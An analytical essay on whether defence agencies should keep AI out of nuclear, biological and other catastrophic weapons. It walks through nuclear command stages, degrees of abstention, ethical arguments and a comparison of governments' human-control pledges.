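# Whether Defence Agencies Should Keep AI out of Weapons That Could Alter the World, and When National Defence Justifies Using It

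## What it means to put AI into a weapon that could alter the world

A weapon that could alter the world is one that could kill millions of people or set a civilisation back for generations. Nuclear and biological weapons could do this, and some analysts would add very large swarms of autonomous drones and cyber attacks on the systems a society depends on. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in work related to nuclear weapons in particular. Whether defence agencies should refuse to do this, and what threat to a nation could justify it, depends largely on which task the AI would do.

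Anyone who wants AI kept out of weapons that could alter the world has to say which weapon and which job, because "AI in weapons" covers too much for a yes or a no. One speaker in *PONI Live Debate*, held at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. That definition covers both a program that predicts when a bomber's fuel pump will wear out and one that would order a nuclear strike. It arguably covers some very old equipment too. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, Hays (2026) traces automation in American nuclear warning back to the 1950s, when large computers began to process air-defence radar data. The missile-warning radars that followed filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites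 could distinguish a missile's exhaust plume from the background heat. Hays considers today's machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, a change of a different order.

### Four classes of catastrophic weapon

A catastrophic weapon is one whose use could kill millions or do lasting damage to civilisation.

Nuclear weapons could indisputably alter the world. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risk, collect figures on the deaths they have caused and could cause. The bombs of 1945 killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. An American war plan from 1955 anticipated 60 million deaths in the Soviet Union, and the 1962 plan would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths when planners included fallout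 on neighbouring states. Scientists later came to think such projections were too low because they left out environmental damage.

Biological weapons are also catastrophic, because a contagious pathogen multiplies after its release and a small quantity can reach people far from the target, including the attacker's own side. Maas and colleagues cite a 1969 United Nations study that put the cost of one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons. They warn that these estimates are probably well out of date, but a gap that wide still shows why governments put biological weapons in the same category as nuclear ones.

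Mass autonomous swarms are a more doubtful case of a weapon that could alter the world. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. In a swarm, many such weapons coordinate with one another, and the danger comes from their number. Maas and colleagues report a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues that a small anti-personnel drone could cost as little as $100. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the total, 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, somewhat less than one Minuteman III missile with its warheads. On the same assumptions, a million casualties would take two million drones, less than half the roughly five million consumer drones people bought in 2020.

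Maas and colleagues nonetheless doubt that swarms will soon reach a million deaths, their threshold for a global catastrophe. Tiny drones lack range and payload, larger ones cost more, and military production looked small. In 2019 the defence publisher Jane's forecast that the world would buy only 2,000 attack drones in ten years. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast a poor guide. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command (the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces), credits drones with over 70 per cent of more than a million Russian casualties, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. That figure includes the wounded, covers years of fighting, and does not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones. So the argument from low production has weakened, but nobody has yet seen a swarm do to a city what Aguirre fears. Zachary Kallenborn, another analyst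 whom Maas and colleagues quote, thinks swarms could match the atomic bombs of 1945 but probably not most modern nuclear weapons.

There is even less evidence for cyber attacks on vital systems. Most deaths would be indirect, because without electricity water pumps stop, fuel runs short and hospitals fail. The toll would depend on how quickly engineers restored supply, and no attack so far has come close to testing this. American doctrine allows for such attacks without naming them. The Pentagon's 2024 report on nuclear strategy, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), counts a "significant, high-consequence non-nuclear attack" with "strategic-level effect" as a "strategic attack", along with any nuclear attack. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, his written answers to the Senate before he took up his command, Correll stated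 that China and Russia have non-nuclear capabilities "that can cause catastrophic destruction". Neither passage mentions cyber operations, so they are evidence of little more than officials' belief that non-nuclear weapons could also cause catastrophe.

### Deterrence and control

States keep nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect either unacceptable losses or failure. A government that believes a strike on London would bring a strike on its own capital has good reason not to launch one. The threat works only if the victim could still carry it out, so planners value second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine on patrol provides this capability because it is hard to find and could still fire after an enemy had destroyed every silo and airfield.

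Missiles in silos are harder to protect, because the enemy knows where they are. A president who feared losing them could order retaliation while the incoming warheads were still in the air, based only on satellite and radar evidence (launch on warning). The alternatives in Hays's account are to wait for the first detonations (launch under attack) or to absorb the whole strike and then respond (ride out). The United States does not disclose which it would choose, so that no attacker can plan around its choice.

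A conflict can escalate, becoming more violent or wider in scope, without anyone intending it. Hays mentions a satellite network called AEHF, which can carry nuclear orders but mostly carries conventional military traffic. If an enemy jammed it to confuse an army in the field, officials in Washington might think the enemy was cutting the president off from the nuclear forces.

The usual terms for human control refer to a loop. A system with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person selects or authorises the attack, as when two officers must both act before a missile leaves its silo. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself, but a person can stop it, as when a warship's close-in gun fires on incoming missiles while an officer stands ready to switch it off. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time, which was already true of the homing torpedoes of the Second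 World War once they were in the water.

Governments use these terms loosely. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, find that states share no definitions and have yet to specify which actions need a person. American policy promises a human in the loop for nuclear use, but TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want humans "in or at least on the loop". The difference matters because an attack cannot proceed until a person in the loop acts, whereas a person on the loop has to notice a mistake and object in time to stop it.

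### From alert to launch

Nuclear command and control, often written NC3, is the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn of attack and carry a leader's order to nuclear forces. It differs from country to country, and most governments hide how theirs works. Hays describes the American system by imagining a Russian first strike.

His scenario starts before any missile is launched. Relations between NATO and Russia have collapsed, intruders are probing military networks, and Russian mobile missiles are leaving their bases. Analysts have to work out whether Russia is bluffing or preparing to attack. Even at this early stage, intelligence analysts can use AI to search satellite images and other data and flag what has moved. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, does this kind of work for conventional forces.

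The next stage is warning, in which infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars at sites such as Clear in Alaska track the incoming missiles. To reduce false alarms, the United States requires independent kinds of sensor to agree. Warning time is perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for an attack from another continent and only a few minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine. AI could merge the streams of data and separate real launches from space debris or reflected sunlight, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile tracks in clutter. Su and colleagues worry about both false alarms and missed launches. Hays points out that the older warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use but many of the newer, cheaper ones have not, so a person or a program must decide how much weight to give their data.

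Officers then hold a series of conferences over secure links, first to assess the warning, then to confirm the attack and coordinate a response, and finally to send the order. Hays sees AI's main promise here as gaining time, because a clearer warning earlier would let more people confer for longer.

The president also needs options. A military aide carries a briefcase with strike plans. Planners drew up most of them long in advance, and Strategic Command can adapt others to the crisis. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, imagines software that helps the president choose among the options by identifying targets that matter little for the president's aim or have already been destroyed by other means. Hays adds programs that would simulate an adversary's reaction to each move.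 There have been few nuclear crises from which such a program could learn. According to Su and colleagues, this shortage pushes developers towards large language models, which are trained on text and produce answers and plans in words.

Software might determine which images the analysts see, how certain the warning looks and which options the president receives. People who speak of keeping "the decision" human usually have a later moment in mind, when the president chooses one of those options and proves his or her identity with codes from a card.

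The order goes out as a short encrypted message over several channels at once, including satellites, radio aircraft and very low frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. AI could detect jamming and reroute the traffic faster than an operator. The crews who receive the message check it against sealed codes. The two-person rule prevents anyone from acting alone, and on most American weapons an electronic lock blocks arming until the right code arrives. AI might spot a forged order at this stage, but it might also speed up a step that, as Hays points out, the locks' designers slowed on purpose to give people a last chance to check.

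Targeting is involved at every stage and may continue after launch. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher in a forest. If the intelligence is slightly old, planners may assign two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it, and AI that tracked the launcher better could reduce that number. He also describes a more radical possibility, perhaps thirty years away, in which the president approves "option 1A" and autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. Once a person had decided to use nuclear weapons, software would make many of the decisions about where they land.

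If the war goes on, commanders need to know what survived on both sides. Hays expects AI to be useful in estimating this, so the software's damage report would shape their next set of options.

### Two routes outside the chain

AI can affect a catastrophic weapon through its design and upkeep, without playing any part in the alert. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, treats the weapons, delivery systems, platforms and command infrastructure as one nuclear enterprise, and says AI can make it more efficient through tasks such as predictive maintenance. A program that schedules submarine repairs is far removed from the launch decision, though an error might still keep a submarine in harbour. A biological weapon doesn't need a presidential command system or a radar network, so AI that helped design the pathogen would probably matter more than AI used anywhere else in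 the weapon's use.

The other way is through conventional forces. AI that finds a rival's submarines or mobile launchers, or helps to disable its command network, threatens nuclear weapons without being part of one. Su and colleagues note that this gives even states without a nuclear arsenal a way to disrupt their adversaries' forces. Experts disagree about how near this is. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi doubts that AI is close to making the oceans transparent. Chris McGuire, formerly a State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, thinks it is unsafe to count on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Both are judgements about sensors and software that do not yet exist, or that nobody outside government can examine.

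### Degrees of abstention

Abstention is a defence agency's decision not to use AI in a given function of a catastrophic weapon, whether or not others do the same. It comes in degrees, from weakest to strongest:

1. No AI at launch. People alone decide to fire and carry out the order.
2. No AI in warning or advice either. Software of this kind does not interpret the sensors, summarise the intelligence or propose strikes.
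3. No AI anywhere in the weapon, its design, its upkeep or its communications.
4. No weapon.

Keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons is very different from keeping it out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and people often miss the difference. McGuire, who pressed inside the White House for a rule against AI in the decision, complains that others misstate this as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout the warning system. Even a ban on AI in launch decisions is ambiguous, since it could cover only the first decision to use nuclear weapons or also the use of every weapon after that. McGuire insists that a human make the first decision and expects delegation to AI once a nuclear war is under way, although he would accept a firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

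A ban on AI in warning and advice would be hard to implement. An agency would first have to distinguish machine learning from the automatic filtering that radars have done for decades. It would then have to check for AI's influence on information from conventional forces. The Pentagon is building AI into the networks that link its conventional sensors and commanders, and Hays considers those tools directly relevant to nuclear forces. If the same satellites and analysts serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a nuclear command could ban AI from its own systems and still receive conclusions that AI had shaped.

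Keeping AI out of the whole weapon would also mean giving up uses that few people object to, such as predicting faults or defending communications against hackers. It would not cover submarine-hunting software, whether a rival's or one's own. Only the last degree removes the weapon itself, which the 1972 convention banning biological weapons already requires of its parties for those weapons.

The scale fits nuclear weapons best. A mass autonomous swarm is dangerous because its drones choose targets without waiting for a person, and no staff could approve two million attacks one at a time. Without AI, the swarm is only a large number of small drones, so keeping AI out at the point of attack comes close to giving up the weapon.

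### How much the public knows

Governments publish very little about the AI they have installed. Vaddi, who was an official until recently, calls the integration of AI into each country's military "obviously a well-kept secret".

The United States is the most open. Hays reported in January 2026 that the country had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, though Strategic Command had begun exploring how AI could speed up human decisions. The rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified, so outsiders cannot tell what test an AI program would have to pass. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they mentioned continuing work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists'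 *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will be used first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

Later in 2026 Correll told his command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised the nuclear forces, Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. This need not contradict Scharre and Depp. "Integrating" could mean anything from parts inventories to strike options, and none of these accounts identifies an AI system that now interprets nuclear warning or advises on nuclear use. Vaddi says definitively that no American delivery system has the kind of autonomy he imagines for the future.

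Russia has gone further there, at least in development. In testimony to the US Congress, Gebara (2026) lists a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle, which McGuire identifies as Poseidon, among the novel systems in Russia's modernisation. "Autonomous" here may mean only that the vehicle steers itself without a crew, and the testimony does not describe its software. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering retaliation if the leadership is dead.

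The public knows less about the other nuclear states. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, an opinion essay by Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), claims that all nine nuclear states are building and deploying AI systems that shorten the time between detection and decision. Its examples are narrower than the claim. For India, it cites AI in the platform management of nuclear-capable warships and a targeting system from the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan, neither of which amounts to AI in nuclear command. It also concedes that outside analysts know almost nothing about North Korea's decision-making, which makes it hard to see how anyone could confirm the claim for all nine.

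## The case for abstaining altogether

Some people think a defence agency should keep AI out of catastrophic weapons even if every rival puts it in. Their case is easiest to assess as a set of premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophic weapon could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo it.
2. Nobody can learn by trial how often an AI system in such a weapon would fail, or predict how it would behave in a war unlike any before.
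3. A machine cannot bear responsibility for mass killing.
4. Most of the people who would die never agreed to the risk.
5. It is wrong to impose a risk of this kind on others when one could refuse to.
6. A rival's use of AI changes none of this.

So a defence agency should refuse AI in any function that could affect whether, when or against whom someone uses the weapon.

That conclusion covers warning and advice as well as launch, but not a program that schedules submarine repairs. The sixth premise makes the refusal unconditional. If Russia connected unreliable software to its missiles, American software would be no more reliable. A critic can accept this and still make a separate claim about deterrence, that a rival's AI makes abstention more dangerous.

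### Who holds this view

Few of the institutions that campaigners cite in support of abstention fully endorse it. Some reject the weapons themselves, and others ask only that people stay in control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from governments to protect people in armed conflict, rejects nuclear weapons. Its paper *Reshaping risk reduction* (2026), for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calls the consequences of a detonation "too catastrophic for such a risk ever to be acceptable". The paper does not mention AI, but it warns that new technology makes command networks more complex and more vulnerable.

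The ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* takes a more permissive line on military AI than full abstention. The ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot understand, predict and explain, and to restrict all others. It also accepts AI decision support, which it thinks could reduce civilian harm if people still make the legal judgements. The question of whether to allow AI hardly arises for biological weapons, because the law already forbids them with or without it.

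Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, objects to machines making life and death decisions. In *Military and killer robots*, it says that it doesn't oppose military AI in general, though it is often thought to, and that it doesn't want to ban weapons under meaningful human control.

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, comes closer to abstention. Its statement to the same treaty conference (Holy See, 2026) supported efforts to "prohibit and regulate" the use of AI and other emerging technologies in relation to nuclear weapons, without specifying which uses it would prohibit. It also called for the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared later that month. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes a passage in which Leo insists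 that nobody may delegate lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes". He also wants to "disarm" AI. According to the article *‘AI needs to be disarmed’*, he means strict regulation, not an end to its development.

Nobel laureates have made two declarations, and the second is stronger. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), which gathered about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts in Chicago, asked for "meaningful and enhanced human control", more time for decisions and at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons, but not for a ban on AI. The *Rome Declaration* (2026), issued by the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly that met near Rome in July 2026, opposes letting an automated system make the final decision to launch. It also calls for the elimination of nuclear weapons and for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, which seems to leave room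 for careful integration. A press report by Mares, *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, made the treaty sound stricter by describing it as "banning" AI from launch systems.

Individual scholars make the case more bluntly. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly's *AI interview* that war is a social and political problem that more technology cannot solve. She thinks the ethical justifications for military AI fail, especially for autonomous weapons. Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, doubts that meaningful human control of autonomous weapons is possible. If he is right, anyone who demands such control should refuse the weapons.

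Full abstention is therefore mostly a position that one can build from these people's premises, and most of them stop short of it.

### Harm that leaves no room for trial and error

Engineers make most dangerous machines safer by studying failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault and the manufacturer corrects it. Defence agencies cannot rely on this method for nuclear weapons, because correcting a fault after it had caused an accidental nuclear war would be too late.

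Testing cannot easily show that such a system is reliable enough. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a warning program would cause a mistaken launch in fewer than one nuclear crisis in 1,000, an agency would need about 3,000 crises without a failure, and there have been only a few. An agency could simulate thousands more, but these count as trials only if they resemble real crises, and nobody can confirm that they do.

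Wendell Wallach's example shows why a small error rate matters. Under pressure to save lives, a commander sends out an autonomous drone with a powerful munition. The commander believes it has an 87 per cent chance of success and a 13 per cent chance of failure, and doesn't know of a further 1 per cent chance that it will escalate the war. Risk is probability multiplied by impact, so if the impact of escalation were large enough, that 1 per cent chance could outweigh everything else. If commanders took the same gamble 100 independent times, the chance of at least one escalation would be about 63 per cent.

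A philosophical argument also supports refusing before anyone has estimated the risk. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) applies the work of Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who wrote in 1979 that modern technology threatened the continuity of human life. Jonas thought people could identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve. He therefore wanted them to imagine a technology's worst consequences and let the resulting fear guide them.

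The best reply is that human decision-makers make mistakes too. The laureates of 2025 conceded this when they asked for two people in every decision. The world has avoided accidental nuclear war for about 80 years, but by the same statistical rule, that record shows only that the annual risk is probably below 4 per cent, even on the generous assumption that every year was equally risky. Refusing AI that made false alarms rarer would also be risky. Mallory Stewart, a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control, wants constant re-evaluation of AI's dangers, but she told Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that cutting it off entirely "is also a problem".

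Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch is *q* without AI and *r* with it, and the loss is *L*. The expected harm is *qL* without AI and *rL* with it, so AI increases the expected harm only if *r* is greater than *q*. Irreversibility makes *L* enormous, but *L* is the same in both cases. Jonas's rule has the same difficulty, because the worst outcome is a nuclear war whether or not the agency abstains. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify abstaining. There must also be some reason to think that AI would make a mistaken launch more likely, or at least that nobody could tell whether it would.

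Abstainers have a good answer about warning systems, which is that governments could get the same safety another way. The ICRC wants nuclear states to take their weapons off high alert, promise never to use them first, announce missile exercises in advance and re-establish joint early-warning centres. A president who did not have to decide within minutes could wait to find out whether an alarm was false, and faster software would matter less. This is a good argument about what governments ought to do, but a government that kept its missiles on high alert and also refused better warning software would get neither benefit.

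### Responsibility for mass killing

A machine cannot stand trial, feel guilt or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Stop Killer Robots argues that after an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, nobody would know whether to blame the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander. In an open letter published by the coalition, retired lieutenant colonel John MacBride objects that such machines "could and would attack with impunity".

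A 1999 speech, retold by Angry Planet, shows what human responsibility might add. General George Lee Butler was the last head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles. When he found that the war plan assigned some 10,000 weapons to 12,500 targets, he decided to study each target individually. He reasoned that if there were only one target, he would have to know everything about it, and that having thousands made him no less responsible. He came to regard much of what he had believed about nuclear strategy as wrong or "simply morally intolerable", whereas software could scan the same list without prompting any reconsideration of the strategy.

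Responsibility can still rest with the commander. The ICRC's own legal view is that the people who use a system, not the system itself, must obey the law of war and remain accountable for the attacks they decide on. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do is responsible for releasing it. Wallach doubts that anyone would enforce this, since the commander in his example could point to national security and the high odds of success. He is probably right, but enforcement is also doubtful for nuclear weapons without AI, because a large nuclear war might leave no court to try anybody.

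Punishment afterwards therefore matters less here than hesitation beforehand. Someone who knows they will be responsible for the deaths might stop, and a program has no such reason to stop. But Butler's story also counts against the argument. He doubted that anyone before him had examined every target, because separate groups had handled separate sections of the plan. Even without AI, people had divided the responsibility until nobody felt the whole of it.

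The argument is strongest against software that fires a weapon or chooses its targets. If the software only interprets radar signals, a person still makes the decision and can answer for it. An abstainer then has to argue that the person will approve whatever the machine suggests. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* raises this concern about early warning and nuclear command, but the concern is a prediction about behaviour that evidence could disprove.

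### Software in a war that has never happened

AI systems work best with clear goals and plenty of representative data, and war provides neither. The ICRC points out that enemies deceive each other and change their tactics once fighting starts, so data from before the war quickly lose their value. A system that keeps learning may change its behaviour after an attack has begun. When several programs feed into one decision, an error in one can spread through the rest. The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon is legally indiscriminate if its users cannot predict its effects with reasonable certainty, because they then cannot direct it at a lawful target.

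Nuclear war is the extreme case. Only the attacker had nuclear weapons in 1945, so there is no record of how two nuclear-armed governments behave once they begin to use them on each other. A developer could train a program on exercises and simulations, but good results would mainly show that its decisions matched the views of the people who wrote them. The Holy See (2025) warned at the United Nations that AI in nuclear command would shorten the time for decisions and bring "an unprecedented level of uncertainty".

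Human beings have no experience of such a war either. Presidents and officers rehearse with the same exercises, and most presidents have probably done so very little. Engineers can run a program through a million variations of an attack and inspect its mistakes, which they could never do with a president. Some tasks also have real training data. For example, software can learn to recognise a missile's exhaust from the many rocket launches and missile tests that states carry out every year.

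Both sides of this dispute can cite the case of Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. Parke (2023) asks whether he would have made the same call, or even had the chance to make it, if AI had been involved. A defender of AI can reply that a machine caused the false alarm and that a better one might not have raised it. But Petrov reportedly thought it odd that an American first strike would consist of only five missiles, a judgement about what an enemy would plausibly do that did not come from the warning system.

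Every copy of a program also has the same flaws, whereas if one officer misreads a signal, a colleague might read it correctly. The unpredictability argument is thus strong against software that infers an adversary's intentions or recommends strikes, but weaker against software that sorts sensor data, at least until the enemy works out how to fool it.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Fallout and the climatic effects of a nuclear war would reach countries that had no part in it. The ICRC therefore says that every state has a direct stake in reducing nuclear risk, although nuclear-armed states and their allies bear the main responsibility.

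Schwarz makes a broader version of the argument. She points out that the great powers promoting military AI have not been the targets of the expeditionary wars of the last half century, and argues that the countries more likely to be targets should have a larger say. "What affects everyone should be decided by everyone," she told Computer Weekly. She was talking about military AI in general, not nuclear weapons, but her principle seems to apply even more strongly to them. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay informed by humanitarian work in the Global South, adds that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

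But nobody in Kenya or Peru agreed to the existing nuclear arsenals either, or to the error rate of the people and radars that control them. If AI would make a mistaken launch less likely, people there would presumably want it. Lack of consent is a powerful objection to possessing nuclear weapons, and the Holy See and the ICRC make similar arguments against them. As an objection to adding AI, it again depends on whether AI raises the risk.

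A narrower objection remains, because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret and bystanders cannot check a claim that new software has made those systems safer. An agency that says its use of AI also benefits foreigners is asking them to take its word on something that could kill them. That seems a fair reason to demand evidence and outside scrutiny before accepting AI in these systems, but it would not justify refusing AI that had passed such scrutiny.

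### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The arguments so far concern adding AI to weapons that are already catastrophic, but a drone swarm would not be catastrophic without its AI. Common Dreams (2022) described a scenario in which a military force buys a million cheap drones, each the size of a deck of cards and carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill one person. Together they would carry three tonnes of explosive, whereas the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes. The swarm could still kill a great many people because its AI would direct each charge to a particular person.

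A small group could release a million autonomous drones without anyone else's cooperation, whereas an army with rifles needs many people who are willing to shoot, some of whom may refuse or desert. Stop Killer Robots says such weapons need no rare materials, so factories could mass-produce them and armed groups could acquire them. The weapons could also use sensors to select victims by ethnicity, sex, age or style of dress. Even a ruthless attacker has some reason not to use a nuclear weapon, since it destroys the city along with its people, but a swarm might remove that reason by leaving the city intact.

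Such a swarm may still be some way off, and nets, jamming and guns would stop part of it. But the case for abstaining is unusually clear here, because an agency that refused would be giving up a means of killing large numbers of people without deciding on each death, not a safer warning system.

Abstention could also cover only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A country facing an armoured invasion could keep its anti-tank swarm under this rule. The rule's weakness is that new software might turn an anti-tank drone into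 an anti-personnel one, and the ICRC warns that anti-personnel weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals. The draft text before the governments did not ban targeting people, and according to A News their review conference ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years.

A treaty on conventional weapons might not cover the most dangerous case, the automated release of nuclear weapons. ICRAC, a group of scholars who work on robot arms control, has raised this concern and wants a forum that can deal with autonomy in all weapons.

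### The appeal to public conscience

Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that most of humanity finds them abhorrent, and international law gives that belief some weight. In 1899 the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed what is now called the Martens clause for the preamble of a Hague convention on land warfare. Under the clause, people in cases no treaty covers are still protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. States repeated the idea in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It is well suited to new weapons, which usually appear before there is a treaty to cover them. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether public revulsion alone can make a weapon illegal or only reminds governments that older rules still apply.

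It is also hard to say what the public conscience dictates. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calls it "morally repugnant" for machines to take lives without human control, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Pope Francis said much the same in 2024, and Pope Leo has since. According to A News, 163 states backed a resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* presents the laureates as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience". But nobody elected the laureates, and governments vote for many reasons besides conscience. Opinion polls would be more direct evidence if they asked about specific uses of AI, since someone who thinks killer robots are wrong may not object to a computer helping to distinguish a missile from a reflection of the sun.

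The International Court of Justice considered the Martens clause in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It found that using these weapons would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether this would still be true in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake.

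## The case for using AI while people keep the decision to fire

Seven of the nine governments that own nuclear weapons have said publicly that people will stay in control of the weapons or of the decision to use them. This promises much less than keeping AI out altogether, because it still lets them use AI for much of the work around that decision. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

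People who defend this position mostly agree with those who would keep AI out of these weapons that it should not make the decision to launch. But they would use it for warning, advice and communications, where they think it could make a mistaken war less likely. Their position is sound only if a leader can still make the decision when software has shaped the information behind it.

### What the governments have promised

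The US military divides nuclear command into five functions, which the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Force management means training, deploying and maintaining forces. Planning means writing and revising strike plans. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making means the review and consultation that lead to an order, and force direction means carrying out that order.

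A promise about "the decision to use" nuclear weapons covers only decision-making. Adding "informing" extends it to monitoring and planning, and adding "executing" extends it to directing forces.

| Statement | Key words | Warning and advice? | Carrying out the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes | Yes |
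| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Unclear |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | No | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | people take "the ultimate responsibility" and control "all relevant weapons systems" | Unclear | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Unclear |
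| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pakistan, comment to the United Nations | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | Unclear |

Suppose software reads the radar data, reports an attack and recommends one response, and the president approves it half a minute later. This would not break the 2024 pledge as the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records it. Under the three Western governments' *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), people would also have had to control, and take part in, assessing the radar data and preparing the advice. Even that text doesn't forbid AI in these tasks or mention AI at all. The three governments promised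 human control and involvement only for "critical" actions, and they did not specify which actions those are.

The narrower pledge still mattered diplomatically. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point. States may be less willing to accept the broader wording. Shanahan notes that the State Department included it in a draft declaration on responsible military AI, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Pakistan did accept another form of it when it endorsed the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea.

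In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress protected the human role in carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not mention informing that decision. It also recommended careful use of AI in early-warning networks, communications, planning and warhead modelling. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets the policy in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people authorise any use of the weapons.

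The Trump administration brought "informing" back in its May 2026 report to the conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but dropped the words "all actions critical to". The old wording required a person at every critical step, whereas a single officer who signed off on the whole warning picture might satisfy the new one. The drafters may have intended no change, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation. The report is probably the best guide to current American policy on this point, because the Pentagon does not plan a new review of nuclear policy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

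The newsletter essay *Messages from Moscow* finds no Russian promise of this kind before Russia's statement to the same conference. The statement covers the whole nuclear field but names no specific function, and a human role can be "decisive" while software does nearly everything else. China's wording has a different gap, because a leader can bear ultimate responsibility for a choice that software effectively made. China also said that human control was meant to prevent unauthorised actions, which has little to do with a leader who acts on bad advice.

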